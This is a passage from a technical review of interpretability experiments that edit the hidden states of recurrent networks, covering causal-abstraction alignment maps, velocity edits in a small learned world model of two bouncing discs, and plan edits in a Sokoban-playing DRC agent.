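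Sutter and colleagues then trained non-linear maps to see whether this happens in practice. On the hierarchical equality task, these maps scored close to 100% at all three layers, including the third, where rotations had failed. That failure had looked like evidence of where the network merges its variables. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% on a network with random weights. The researchers then tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. The algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. A non-linear map reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

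The assumption that different inputs give different states may fail for some recurrent networks. If a network's state contracts toward a fixed point, the differences left by past inputs gradually shrink, and with finite numerical precision they eventually vanish. But a world model that retains enough of its input to be useful could come close to satisfying the assumption over a 15-step horizon.

### Replies to the objection

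The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. Muratore and Mathis (2026) do this in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, arguing that success with a non-linear alignment shows less. Sutter and colleagues found that as their largest language model trained, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own skill, while the most complex maps were near-perfect from the start. They find this suggestive but admit that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Allowing only linear maps would also have led to the wrong conclusion about the 64-unit copying networks. They would have seemed to have no variable for the symbol at each position, but the onion edit shows that they do.

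The onion edit suggests that a map is better judged by what it fails to fit. For a 64-unit network, the edit has 2,176 adjustable numbers, about as many as a rotation, which has 2,016. It succeeded only 41% of the time on the 64-unit networks that receive no feedback, although those networks copy perfectly. It therefore can't impose its own structure on just any network. The gates also gave independent evidence for a code that decays with position before anyone had fitted the edit. Increment-Up serves as a similar check for linear maps, though its 89% is closer to 97% than one would like for a program that is supposed to fail.

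Another check is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on sentences with names absent from its training data, accuracy was low, as expected if the map had memorised answers. Ordinary held-out data did not reveal this because the test sentences reused the training names. For a counting network, the equivalent would be to fit the map on counts up to 12 and test it on counts from 13 to 20.

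How much a good fit shows also depends on how detailed the high-level model is. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained a language model to add three numbers, then tried to locate the full sum and various partial sums inside it. The full sum fitted perfectly at every layer, even in early layers that had not yet added anything. This happened because the subspace was large enough to hold everything about the input that affects the answer, and swapping all of that always changes the answer as predicted. Partial sums, which specify an order of operations, fitted only partly in the middle layers. Like the full sum, a single variable for the predicted outcome of a rollout can score well simply because the subspace contains whatever determines that outcome.

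Muratore and Mathis similarly observe that interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so any two algorithms that predict the same outputs under the chosen swaps get the same score. Recurrent networks have an advantage here because they produce an output at every step, so one swap can be checked against a whole sequence, as in both the copying and the counting study. Using the same map at every timestep is a further constraint, because the theorem allows a different map for each layer, and each timestep in an unrolled rollout is a set of layers. Someone could still deliberately construct a map that meets this constraint if the state encodes the step number, but an accidental fit becomes less likely.

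Philosophers have long debated a similar claim, that any physical object implements any computation if the definition of "implements" is loose enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of that argument, because the usual reply was to require the right causal structure, and under the theorem that requirement is met. The paper considers whether contrived cases could be ruled out by requiring the parts that carry the variables to be natural in some sense. That seems to describe what experimenters want, but nobody has a test for naturalness that can be run on a hidden state.

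### From symbols to world models

The copying networks made failure easy to interpret. A network that repeats a sequence must have stored it somehow, so when swapping position subspaces failed, Csordás and colleagues knew that the network used some other code and kept looking. A world model, however, can draw plausible images of a rolling ball without representing whether the ball will reach the goal, so a failed swap may mean that the variable is missing.

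Findings about size are also hard to carry over to world models. A 1024-unit network has over 100 units for each of nine symbols, enough for separate subspaces, whereas a 64-unit network has about seven. Dreamer's state is large, but it has to support the reconstruction of whole images, and nobody knows whether that leaves room for separate subspaces. Onion codes may also be rare in world models. Csordás and colleagues point out that these codes suit items that the network needs in order, first to last or the reverse. A transition function, however, needs position and velocity together at every step.

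Symbols also protect these networks from small errors. When a copying network outputs the nearest symbol and reads it back, any slight error in that output disappears. A ball's position has no nearest symbol, so an edit that leaves it slightly wrong can affect every later state.

Neither task includes actions that change what happens next. The only relevant effect of editing a count of 3 is to change the number of responses. In a Dreamer rollout, however, editing a predicted outcome can lead the actor to choose a different action, and the original prediction may then no longer apply.

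## A controlled test: one edit to the state, then twelve imagined steps

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran something close to the rolling-ball thought experiment on a trained network. They changed the velocity of an imagined object by editing the hidden state of a small recurrent world model once, then let the model run for 12 steps without correction. In most rollouts, the objects moved much as they did in a simulator given the same change. The edit used only four dimensions of a 192-dimensional hidden state, but one step later almost none of its effect remained in those four.

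### The network and its training

Two discs move in a square arena and bounce off the walls and each other. Each disc has a position and a velocity in two dimensions, so eight numbers describe the whole scene. The simulator is deterministic. The network receives these numbers directly, with slight noise, at steps 0 to 4 and once more at a chosen step, usually step 7. After that it predicts on its own.

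The hidden state has 64 units for each disc and 64 shared units. Each disc's units consist of 48 GRU memory units and 16 input units. When an observation arrives, a small network computes the input units from the observation and the memories. When none arrives, another small network computes them from the memories alone. This resembles Dreamer, with the memories in place of $h_t$ and the input units in place of $z_t$, but without random sampling.

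Liu and Chen trained the network on pairs of trajectories with the same history. One trajectory in each pair continues normally. In the other, one velocity component of one disc rises or falls by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 at a step between 5 and 9, and the simulator computes what follows. The network was therefore trained on many sudden velocity changes before anyone edited its state, although it always received them as observations.

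### From state differences to an edit

To find where a velocity change appears in the hidden state, Liu and Chen ran the network twice from the same history. One run received the true observation at step 7 and ended in state $h^{F}$ ("factual"). The other received that observation with one velocity component changed and ended in $h^{CF}$ ("counterfactual"). They collected 1,024 differences $h^{CF} - h^{F}$ and used a singular value decomposition to find the $r$ perpendicular directions that reproduce them with the least squared error. These directions are the columns of a matrix $U_r$.

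An affine map, which is a weighted sum plus a constant, then turns a request into an edit. Its input $x$ has 12 numbers: the requested changes to the four velocity components and the eight true positions and velocities at that moment. Its output is a set of $r$ coefficients, which say how far to move along each direction:

$$c = W^{\top}x + b, \qquad h^{*} = h^{F} + U_r\,c$$

Regression on the same 1,024 cases gives $W$ and $b$. At test time, the map has no access to the counterfactual state. The experimenter can specify a change directly, such as "0.132 faster to the right", whereas an interchange intervention needs a source run that contains the desired value.

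The architecture limits where these directions can lie. The GRU memories at step 7 depend only on earlier steps, so a change to one disc's step-7 observation can affect only that disc's input units. All the differences therefore lie within 32 of the 192 units. If the input units respond roughly linearly to velocity, each disc needs two directions, one for each velocity component, for a total of four.

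### Four dimensions are enough

Liu and Chen first checked that the network could predict the altered future when it received the altered observation in the normal way. Otherwise, an edit might fail only because the network was a poor world model. In the three networks used for the final test, at least 92% of these rollouts passed in every condition. They also added the complete difference between the counterfactual and factual states to the factual state. This must reproduce the counterfactual state, since $h^F + (h^{CF} - h^F) = h^{CF}$, so it tests only the editing code.

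A rollout passes if five errors stay below limits fixed in advance. The errors concern the edited velocity, derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, the trajectory over 12 steps, quantities the edit should not change, and consistency with the simulator's physics. Liu and Chen scored two groups of rollouts separately. In one group, the discs do not collide, with or without the edit. In the other, they collide without the edit, and the edit changes the trajectory at least slightly. A network passes if at least 80% of rollouts pass in each group, the median errors are within the limits, and the controls behave as they should. The method passes if two of the three networks pass.

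On the first three networks, subspaces of 1 and 2 dimensions failed and 4 was the smallest size to pass. (The other sizes on the list were 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32, so 3 was not tested.) The result was the same when Liu and Chen replaced the map's coefficients with ideal ones computed from the true state difference, so the smaller subspaces themselves were inadequate. They would be if each of the four velocity components has its own direction, because a two-dimensional subspace would miss half of them. The number 4 probably reflects how many kinds of edit the experiment included, and Liu and Chen likewise warn against reading it as the network's intrinsic dimension.

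They then held the whole procedure fixed and applied it to three newly trained networks. Each network got its own subspace and map, because separately trained networks do not share coordinates. The table gives the share of the 256 rollouts in each group that passed.

| New network | No collision | Collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | Pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | Fail |

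Two of the three passed, which met the requirement. The third failed in the group without collisions, which should be the easier group, although its median errors there were within the limits.

The limits are fairly loose, which makes the percentages less impressive. Liu and Chen measure errors in units of each quantity's typical spread, and in the group without collisions the edited velocity may be off by 0.39 units. A change of 0.132 amounts to between 0.33 and 0.37 units, so an accurate network that received no edit would meet both the velocity and trajectory limits for the two smaller sizes of edit. Only the largest edits, at 0.66 to 0.74 units, clearly distinguish a working edit from none. If the three sizes are equally common, an unedited network could pass on up to two thirds of these rollouts. That would fall short of the 80% requirement, but the third network's 71% is only slightly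 higher than two thirds.

### Controls for an edited rollout

Random edits of the same size as the real ones failed in all three new networks, so an edit's size alone does not produce the intended future. But this is a weak control, because a random direction in 192 dimensions mostly changes the GRU memories, which a real change in the observation doesn't affect at that step. The random edits may have failed because they damaged those memories.

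The wrong-object control is stricter because it applies the same kind of edit to the other disc, with the same kind of units and a similar size of change. Another control applies the edit at the wrong step. Both controls gave the expected results, which makes it much more likely that the edit carries information about a particular disc at a particular time.

None of these controls removes the four dimensions and keeps the rest of the natural response. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) includes such a test on a recurrent agent. Starting the agent from a state it had reached at the end of a successful run cut the time it needed from about 250 steps to 50. Randomising all but the most important dimensions of that state preserved the whole gain, while randomising only those dimensions removed it. The equivalent in the disc experiment would be to add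 $h^{CF} - h^{F}$ without its four-dimensional part and check whether the intended future still follows.

An edit can also produce the right output without changing the value that later steps compute from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested for this in language models that track a state through a series of moves. They edited the model's internal representation of the current state and left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. When they kept the edit and changed the move, the result changed accordingly, which could not happen if the edit only pushed the model toward one answer.

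The disc experiment has no direct equivalent, because every action in it is zero. Collisions are a partial substitute, since the same change in velocity should have different effects depending on where the other disc is. However, the collision group includes any edit that changes the later trajectory by at least 0.0001, and many of those edits may hardly affect the collision. A stricter test would use only cases where the edit causes or prevents a collision.

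### Position edits, where doing nothing also passed

Liu and Chen tried the same method on positions, moving one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 along one axis. The edited rollouts passed the basic test in all three development networks at every size, but so did rollouts with no edit and rollouts with a random edit of equal size. Edits to the wrong disc were not reliably worse than the intended ones in any network. Liu and Chen therefore count the position edits as a failure, although they note that the network may still store positions in a form that a different edit could change.

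The sizes of the edits may explain this result. No position shift exceeds 0.36 units of typical spread, which would be within the limit of 0.39 used for velocity. If the position test had similar limits, an unedited rollout was bound to pass. A position shift also stays the same size until a collision, whereas a velocity change of 0.264 moves a disc by 0.79 over 12 steps. Larger shifts would improve the test, as would scoring each edited rollout by how much it improves on the unedited one.

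### Other steps and two-component edits

The subspace and map fitted at step 7 also worked, unchanged, at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. Two of the three new networks passed at each of these steps, the same number as when the subspace and map were refitted at each step. A fixed map was therefore enough over this range, as one would expect for velocity.

However, each of these edits came right after an observation, and the same small network writes every observation into the input units. The result shows that this network writes velocity in much the same way at steps 5 to 9, but not whether the same edit would work in the middle of an imagined rollout, when the input units have received no observations for several steps and their contents come from the memories.

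The method also worked for requests to change both velocity components of one disc, although the map had been fitted only to single changes. For a given scene, an affine map adds the two single edits together, counting the constant once, so the test was whether the network would respond correctly to the sum. The median network did so in 90% of rollouts, compared with 94% with ideal coefficients and 97% when the network received the altered observation itself. Edits of the same size in the wrong direction did worse, which is good evidence that direction within the subspace matters.

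### An entry point for edits and a closed state

If the four dimensions formed a high-level state with its own dynamics, one could predict their values at the next step from their current values alone. Liu and Chen examined this by fitting a linear approximation $K$ to one step of the network, after rescaling the hidden state so that ordinary variation was equal in every direction. With $P$ as the projection onto the four dimensions, the share of an edit's one-step effect that stays in them is

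$$R = \frac{\lVert PKP\rVert^2}{\lVert KP\rVert^2}$$

The share is the squared effect that remains in the subspace after one step, divided by the total squared effect of changes that start there. It was 1.6% in the networks described so far, and 2.7% to 2.8% in a second set that were also trained on two-component edits. If the effect had spread evenly over all 192 dimensions, 4/192 or 2.1% would have remained. The four dimensions therefore hold about as much of the effect after one step as any other four would.

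*Data-Driven optimal control via Koopman operators and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations* (2026) defines a stricter index, the sine of the largest angle between a subspace and its image under a linear map. The index is at most 1, and it is 0 if the map keeps every vector in the subspace within it. Liu and Chen's figures imply a value of about 0.99 or higher.

How can a subspace that loses the edit so quickly still produce the right future? A toy network with three numbers shows how. Let $a$ be an input slot, $b$ a stored velocity and $p$ a position, with

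$$b_{t+1} = b_t + a_t, \qquad a_{t+1} = 0, \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + b_{t+1}$$

Setting $a$ to 1 raises the velocity by 1 at every later step, so editing one dimension is enough to change the trajectory. But $a$ returns to 0 after one step and then contains no information about where the object is going. The variables $(b, p)$ carry that information forward.

The disc network works in a similar way. At the step after the edit, the GRU memories read the input units, and the network then recomputes the input units from the memories, so the edit survives only through its effect on the memories. A Dreamer model might retain more of an edit in the original directions, because its training includes a term that pulls the prior and posterior toward each other, which this network's training lacks.

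Brains seem to do something comparable. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues recorded neurons in two monkeys as the animals prepared and then made reaches (*Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, 2016). Activity during preparation occupied a subspace almost perpendicular to the one used during movement, but a simple linear transformation linked the two.

Low retention does not by itself rule out a high-level variable, though. One-step consistency puts no limit on how much the variable affects the rest of the network. Suppose one unit holds a constant velocity and 49 others copy it at every step. Only 2% of the effect of editing that unit stays in it, yet a one-variable high-level model describes the unit exactly. The model would fail if the rest of the state influenced the variable. *Software in the natural world* (2024) discusses the corresponding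 property of random processes, called lumpability. A coarse description is lumpable if predicting its future requires only its own present state.

The disc network's architecture shows more clearly than the retention figure that the subspace is not a closed state. During a rollout the network computes the input units entirely from the memories, so their next values depend heavily on what lies outside the subspace. Four velocities could not form a closed state even in a perfect world model, because predicting the discs' velocities after a collision also requires their positions. All eight positions and velocities together could, and the network may well have such a state, probably spread over its memories. Finding it would require a map $\pi$ fitted to states throughout the rollout rather than to differences just after an observation.

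Closed low-dimensional states occur in some trained recurrent networks. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a 100-dimensional network that reports the sign of whichever of two inputs a context signal selects. For a fixed input, the network's state moves quickly onto a curve. Its position along the curve follows a polynomial equation in one variable, with a stable point for each decision and an unstable point between them. Running that equation alone reproduced the network's trajectories with an error of about 3%. The curve attracts nearby states, so disturbances away from it die out. It also bends, so a flat subspace would fit it less well.

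### Whether edited states resemble ordinary ones

Any edit may put a network in a state that it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The same problem arises for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

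Some departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute, but others can make a wrong explanation look right. In one small network from the same work, adding the average difference between two classes to a state moves it into the intended class. For some inputs, however, this result comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every ordinary input of either class, so the edit's success is not evidence of how the network normally classifies inputs. A departure can also have no effect in one context and change the output in another. In a rollout, an edit could therefore look fine for several steps and then go wrong, so running all 12 steps is a better check than reading the velocity right after the edit.

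Liu and Chen's edits are less exposed to this problem than most. Each has a natural counterpart, $h^{CF}$, the state the network reaches when it receives the altered observation, and the map was trained on differences of natural size. By contrast, Shih and colleagues found that two effective steering vectors (directions that experimenters add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour) were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural change between the two conditions. The vectors had almost no effect when scaled down to natural size.

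The edited states differ from their natural counterparts. For two-component requests, Liu and Chen compared each edit with the four-dimensional part of the natural difference, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (opposite). The median was 0.63 in the first set of networks and 0.77 in the second, which had broader training. For vectors of equal length, these values correspond to angles of about 37 and 45 degrees. But the second set produced better rollouts, so distance from the natural state is a poor guide to whether an edit will work. Liu and Chen do not report whether the edited states stay within the range of states the network normally reaches.

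Larger edits, such as one that reverses a disc's direction, would probably work less well. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that moving a language model's activations in a straight line tended to push its predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the curve the activations lie on kept them closer. The velocity edits are short, so a straight line may be a good enough approximation to whatever curve the states follow, but there is little reason to expect the same of a long edit.

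Unedited rollouts also drift, because small one-step errors accumulate and carry imagined states away from the world model's training data, as *GIRL* (2026) describes. An edited state ten steps into a rollout should therefore be compared with unedited imagined states at the same step, as well as with states computed from real observations. If the edited and unedited states have drifted equally far, the edit did not cause the drift.

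### What the training supplied

World models seldom train on pairs of trajectories that share a history and differ by one sudden change. This could matter because a model that only predicts what it observes may learn correlations without learning what would happen under an intervention (Kim, 2026, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*). Liu and Chen trained a third set of networks on ordinary trajectories alone. When these networks received an observation with two altered velocity components, 88% of rollouts passed, compared with 96% for each of the two sets trained on edits. The gap is modest, perhaps because any moderate velocity is an ordinary starting condition in this environment. The final error fell more steeply, from 0.179 with ordinary training to 0.130 with single edits and 0.050 with both kinds.

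Nobody has tried the four-dimensional edit on the networks with ordinary training, so the result could depend on the special training pairs. The hidden states of the ordinarily trained networks responded less additively, which may mean an affine map would fit them less well. On the same scale from 0 to 2, their response to a two-component change differed from the sum of the responses to each component's change alone by 0.86, compared with 0.62 and 0.50 in the other sets.

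The experiment also covers only one architecture, two objects and numerical observations. It has no actions or randomness, so an edit could not change the rollout through an actor's choices or the sampled part of the state, as it could in Dreamer.

Liu and Chen also did not test a high-level causal model as such. They compared the edited rollouts with the simulator, so their scores combine any error in the edit with the world model's prediction error. The simulator's eight numbers and its rules for motion and collision would be a natural first choice for a high-level model, with the starting values decoded from the network's state at the moment of the edit.

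## Interventions on trained agents: plans held in a recurrent state

The disc network predicted a world in which nobody acts. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), introduced by Guez and colleagues in 2019, is the best-studied recurrent network whose predicted future includes its own actions. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner without a target stays there and the level is lost.

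The DRC has no explicit world model. Its training rewarded placing boxes and finishing levels, and included no term for predicting the next board. Researchers infer from its activations that it forms a plan, but this plan is only analogous to an imagined rollout. A rollout generates future states one at a time, whereas the DRC's hidden state holds many future moves at once, spread over the squares of the board. The DRC also differs in that it receives a real observation before every move.

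The usual version, DRC(3,3), has three LSTM layers. Each layer's state is a grid with 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of the board. Each update of a square depends on the 3 × 3 patch around it, so information travels one square per update, except through a pooled summary of the whole board. The layers run in order three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick, and the third layer's output feeds the first layer at the next tick.

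### A plan laid out over the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan square by square. They defined two variables for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either variable is "never" if the event doesn't happen. A linear probe that used only the state's 32 numbers at a square predicted both variables far better than a probe on the raw board. Adding the numbers from surrounding squares hardly helped, so the state stores the information about each square at that square's own position. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets.

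In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on a separately trained DRC. On hard levels, the probes had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 86% for box directions and 72% for agent directions. The box probe still predicted at least 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps in advance.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that many single channels in that same network represent parts of the plan, and labelled 59 of its 96 channels as path channels. A high value in a "box right" channel at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

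The weights between these channels show how a route grows. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a row and its target is square 5. The plan needs a "right" mark on each square from 1 to 4. The input weights place the first marks next to the box and the target, say on squares 1 and 4. Recurrent weights then copy the mark at 1 forward to 2 and the mark at 4 backward to 3, which completes the route. Weaker weights copy marks between channels for different directions, so routes can turn.

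Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along a route through the same weights and erase it. The network can then extend another route. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. These rules contain part of a transition model, since they encode that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. On boards much larger than those used in training, the marks fade after 10 to 15 squares. Scaling up the recurrent weights let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, but scaling them further could make the activations chaotic.

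### Two clocks

The hidden state $h_{t,n}$ is indexed by $t$, which counts moves in the game, and $n$, which counts ticks within a move. Let $B$ be the direction in which the next box will leave a certain square. A high-level model that contains $B$ needs a transition rule for moves and another for ticks. The rule for moves is mostly bookkeeping: $B$ keeps its value until a box leaves the square, and then refers to the next box that will. The rule for ticks has to describe how the network computes $B$, so it amounts to the planning algorithm.

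Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 ticks to compute on an unchanged board. Over those ticks, the decoded plan became a better predictor of what the agent later did. They had trained the probes only on the third tick of each move, so comparisons between third ticks are the cleanest. In some levels, the agent first planned to push a box into a corridor that the box would then block, and in later ticks it replaced this plan with a longer route that worked.

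The number of ticks the agent needs to form a plan depends on the level. Bush and colleagues built levels where the obvious first push closes off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three moves of standing still to do so when it was 14 squares long. An alignment that treats the plan as finished after a fixed number of ticks will therefore fail on long routes.

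The agent also uses moves to gain extra ticks without being forced to. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues observed that it often walks in a small circle early in a level, touching no box, although every step reduces its reward. The plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of these circles, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes, and it then improved about 1.6 times as fast per move. Forcing the agent to stand still for six moves at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. When the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of moves of standing still, the agent's next 30 moves were unchanged in at least 60% of levels, so the circle's effect in those levels came from the extra updates and not from the walking.

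Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) show in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* that several ticks per move aren't essential. They trained related agents that make one pass through their layers per move. The best large two-layer agent solved 98% of test levels with a carried state and 53% without one. Using the probes of Bush and colleagues, they found that a two-layer agent began with a less complete plan than a four-layer agent but caught up over the next few moves and performed almost equally well. So the same stage of planning may happen in a later layer in one agent and at a later move in another.

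A single channel can represent different things at different ticks or different moves. In the 2025 paper's network, one channel in the third layer marks the agent's position at the first tick of a move, but at the last tick it indicates across the whole board that the next move is left. An experimenter who edited the channel at the wrong tick would change a different variable from the one intended.

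As the agent moves, its plan passes from long-term to short-term channels. Short-term channels predict roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels the next 10 to 50. Suppose one box will be pushed right from a square at move 6 and another will be pushed down from the same square at move 20. Until move 6, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, so a long-term channel holds "down". After the first push, the suppression stops and "down" moves into the short-term channel. A fixed map to the short-term channel would miss the second push for the first six moves. A probe that weights both kinds of channel might detect it, but $B$ as Bush and colleagues define it covers only the next push. A complete high-level model would need a second variable for the later push.

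### Writing a different route into the state

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the decoded plan on 200 handmade levels where the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short option. To change this, they added probe vectors to the cell state $g$ at particular squares:

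$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for class $k$. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
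|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors do much better, but random vectors surprisingly succeed about a third of the time in some conditions. Their success rate also varied greatly between sets of vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's path. Some random vectors probably disturb the state along the short route enough to make the agent avoid it. A stricter control would write a valid plan for some other route.

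When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and kept only the direction at the start of the long route, the intervention succeeded less often, especially for the agent's path, where the drop was much larger than for the box's route. Much of the effect on the agent's path therefore came from blocking the short route.

Another 200 levels provide more interesting evidence because, to succeed, an edit to one part of the plan had to change another part. Each level has a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing the box onto that target makes the level unsolvable. The agent always makes this mistake unless it first stands still for a few moves. Bush and colleagues wrote into the state only that the agent would step onto the entrance square. In many levels the agent then pushed the box out of the way and solved the level, as it does after standing still. This edit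 worked well in the second layer, where an edit to the box's direction worked no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box edit was more successful. A variable's layer therefore matters, as well as its tick and move.

### Tests on ordinary levels

Handmade levels offer two clear routes, and most Sokoban levels don't. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran their tests on hard levels from the standard collection. They call a plan causally represented if it meets two conditions. A simple model $m$ must predict the agent's future actions from the current hidden state $z_t$ and the later board $s_k$,

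$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t$$

and this must remain true after someone modifies $z_t$. Their edit moves the state just far enough for the probe's score for the chosen direction to reach a set level, and sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

Edits to a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have made the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box against a wall it later had to leave. The success rate rises to 82.5% if a case counts as a success when at least one of the three alternative directions works without an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's direction worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more lenient count. Yet the agent probe's predictions were far better than its edits, with an F1 score of 72%.

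The 2025 paper edited the labelled channels directly and used a similarly lenient count, in which any alternative action was enough:

| What the edit changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Channels for the immediate next action | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box probe, from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

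Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. This would explain the large improvement for the agent's direction, while the improvement for boxes is small. The scores near 100% are weak evidence of planning. These channels feed the output almost directly, so editing them only shows where the network stores a decision it has already made.

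Their ablation erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, but let the network recompute the channels from a single observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%. The network therefore depends on a plan that it carries from move to move and can't fully rebuild in three ticks.

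These findings are easier to decode than to test causally, at least for AI agents doing the research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. The team recovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 findings. It did best on the probing results and never found that routes grow from both ends.

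### Whether an edited plan lasts

Once an edit stops, the network may keep the new plan, repair it by returning to a better one, or overwrite it before it affects any move. The main experiments of Bush and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because they used held edits, adding the "never" vectors at every step and the direction vector until the agent had made the move in question. The success rates in the 2024 and 2025 papers measure the agent's response to each edit, not what happened to the plan afterwards.

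The direct evidence on persistence comes mostly from single levels:

| What the experimenters wrote | How long they held it | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equally good paths | First move only | Followed that path |
| A roundabout box route on a nearly empty board | Four moves | Followed it for four moves, then took a shorter route |
| Two partly built box routes, one longer | Starting state only | Completed the longer route |

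The first two rows come from the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues. They also report that the network usually forms and follows a better plan once they stop enforcing a poor one, but they don't say how often. They suggest that the conflict arises because they edited only one square, so the activations for the other squares still encoded the old plan. Copies of the old plan may also remain at the edited square, since the network has six channels for pushing a box down, spread over two layers.

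The third row, from the 2025 paper, is the clearest case of a one-shot edit that lasts. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two routes of 13 and 7 moves into the starting state and left each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then kept the longer one. When they left the long route three squares short and the short route two squares short, it kept the short one. On ordinary boards, "choose the shortest route" and "choose the first route to connect strongly" nearly always give the same answer, because short routes connect sooner. This edit separates the two rules, as the swaps in the counting networks separated Up-Down from Up-Up. The result favours the "first to connect" rule, but it comes from only one board.

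Changes to the board also test whether a plan persists. After the agent had planned a route, Bush and colleagues added a wall across it, and in all five examples they show, the plan changed to a route around the wall. When they removed a wall and opened a better route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops improving them. If so, a full route written consistently into every layer might last longer than the single-square edits in the 2024 study.

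The network also overwrites marks on its own. When the agent or a box moves, the new observation adds a negative value at its new position, which erases the completed move from the plan. The same mechanism could erase an edited mark that no longer fits the board. Negative values from neighbouring squares erase marks too. Taufeeque and colleagues took cases where a mark beside a negative neighbour had lost more than half its strength in one step, and reran them with the neighbour's value made positive. The mark then survived in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for short-term channels because they also suppress each other when directions compete.

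An edit to the hidden state can keep affecting the agent's behavior after the edit itself has faded, because the agent's moves change the board. Once the agent has pushed a box one square along the long route, that route may be the best one left, and even a network that replanned from scratch would follow it. This may partly explain why box edits without the "never" vectors held up better than path edits, since an agent can usually walk back but can't pull a box. The 2024 study also includes a network without a recurrent state, which recomputes its plan from the board at every move, so an edit to it could last only by changing the board. To isolate the hidden state's effect, an experimenter could edit it once, force the agent to stand still for five moves, and decode the plan at each of the 15 ticks. None of these studies reports such a test.

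### How close this comes to an interchange test

These studies used probe vectors or set channels to chosen values, rather than swapping in values from another run, and often used a strength picked because it worked. Bush and colleagues found that stronger edits eventually reduced success, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range.

The larger gap is that none of them specifies a complete high-level model. The definition of a causally represented plan specifies how a plan should determine actions, but not how the plan changes between ticks. Without that rule, a failed edit is ambiguous. If the network doesn't push a box into a dead end after an edit, this is evidence against a model in which the agent always follows $B$, but it is consistent with a model that includes a check for dead ends. The 49% and 82.5% figures differ partly because this case is handled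 differently in each.

Researchers also disagree about what the rule is. Bush and colleagues describe a search that evaluates routes from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, since they found no record of each plan's value. Their 2025 paper describes competing routes whose activations act somewhat like values. This description comes closest to a usable high-level model, with marks that extend, stop at walls, fade and suppress each other. Four more trained networks showed similar channels and extension weights. But the description doesn't explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route.

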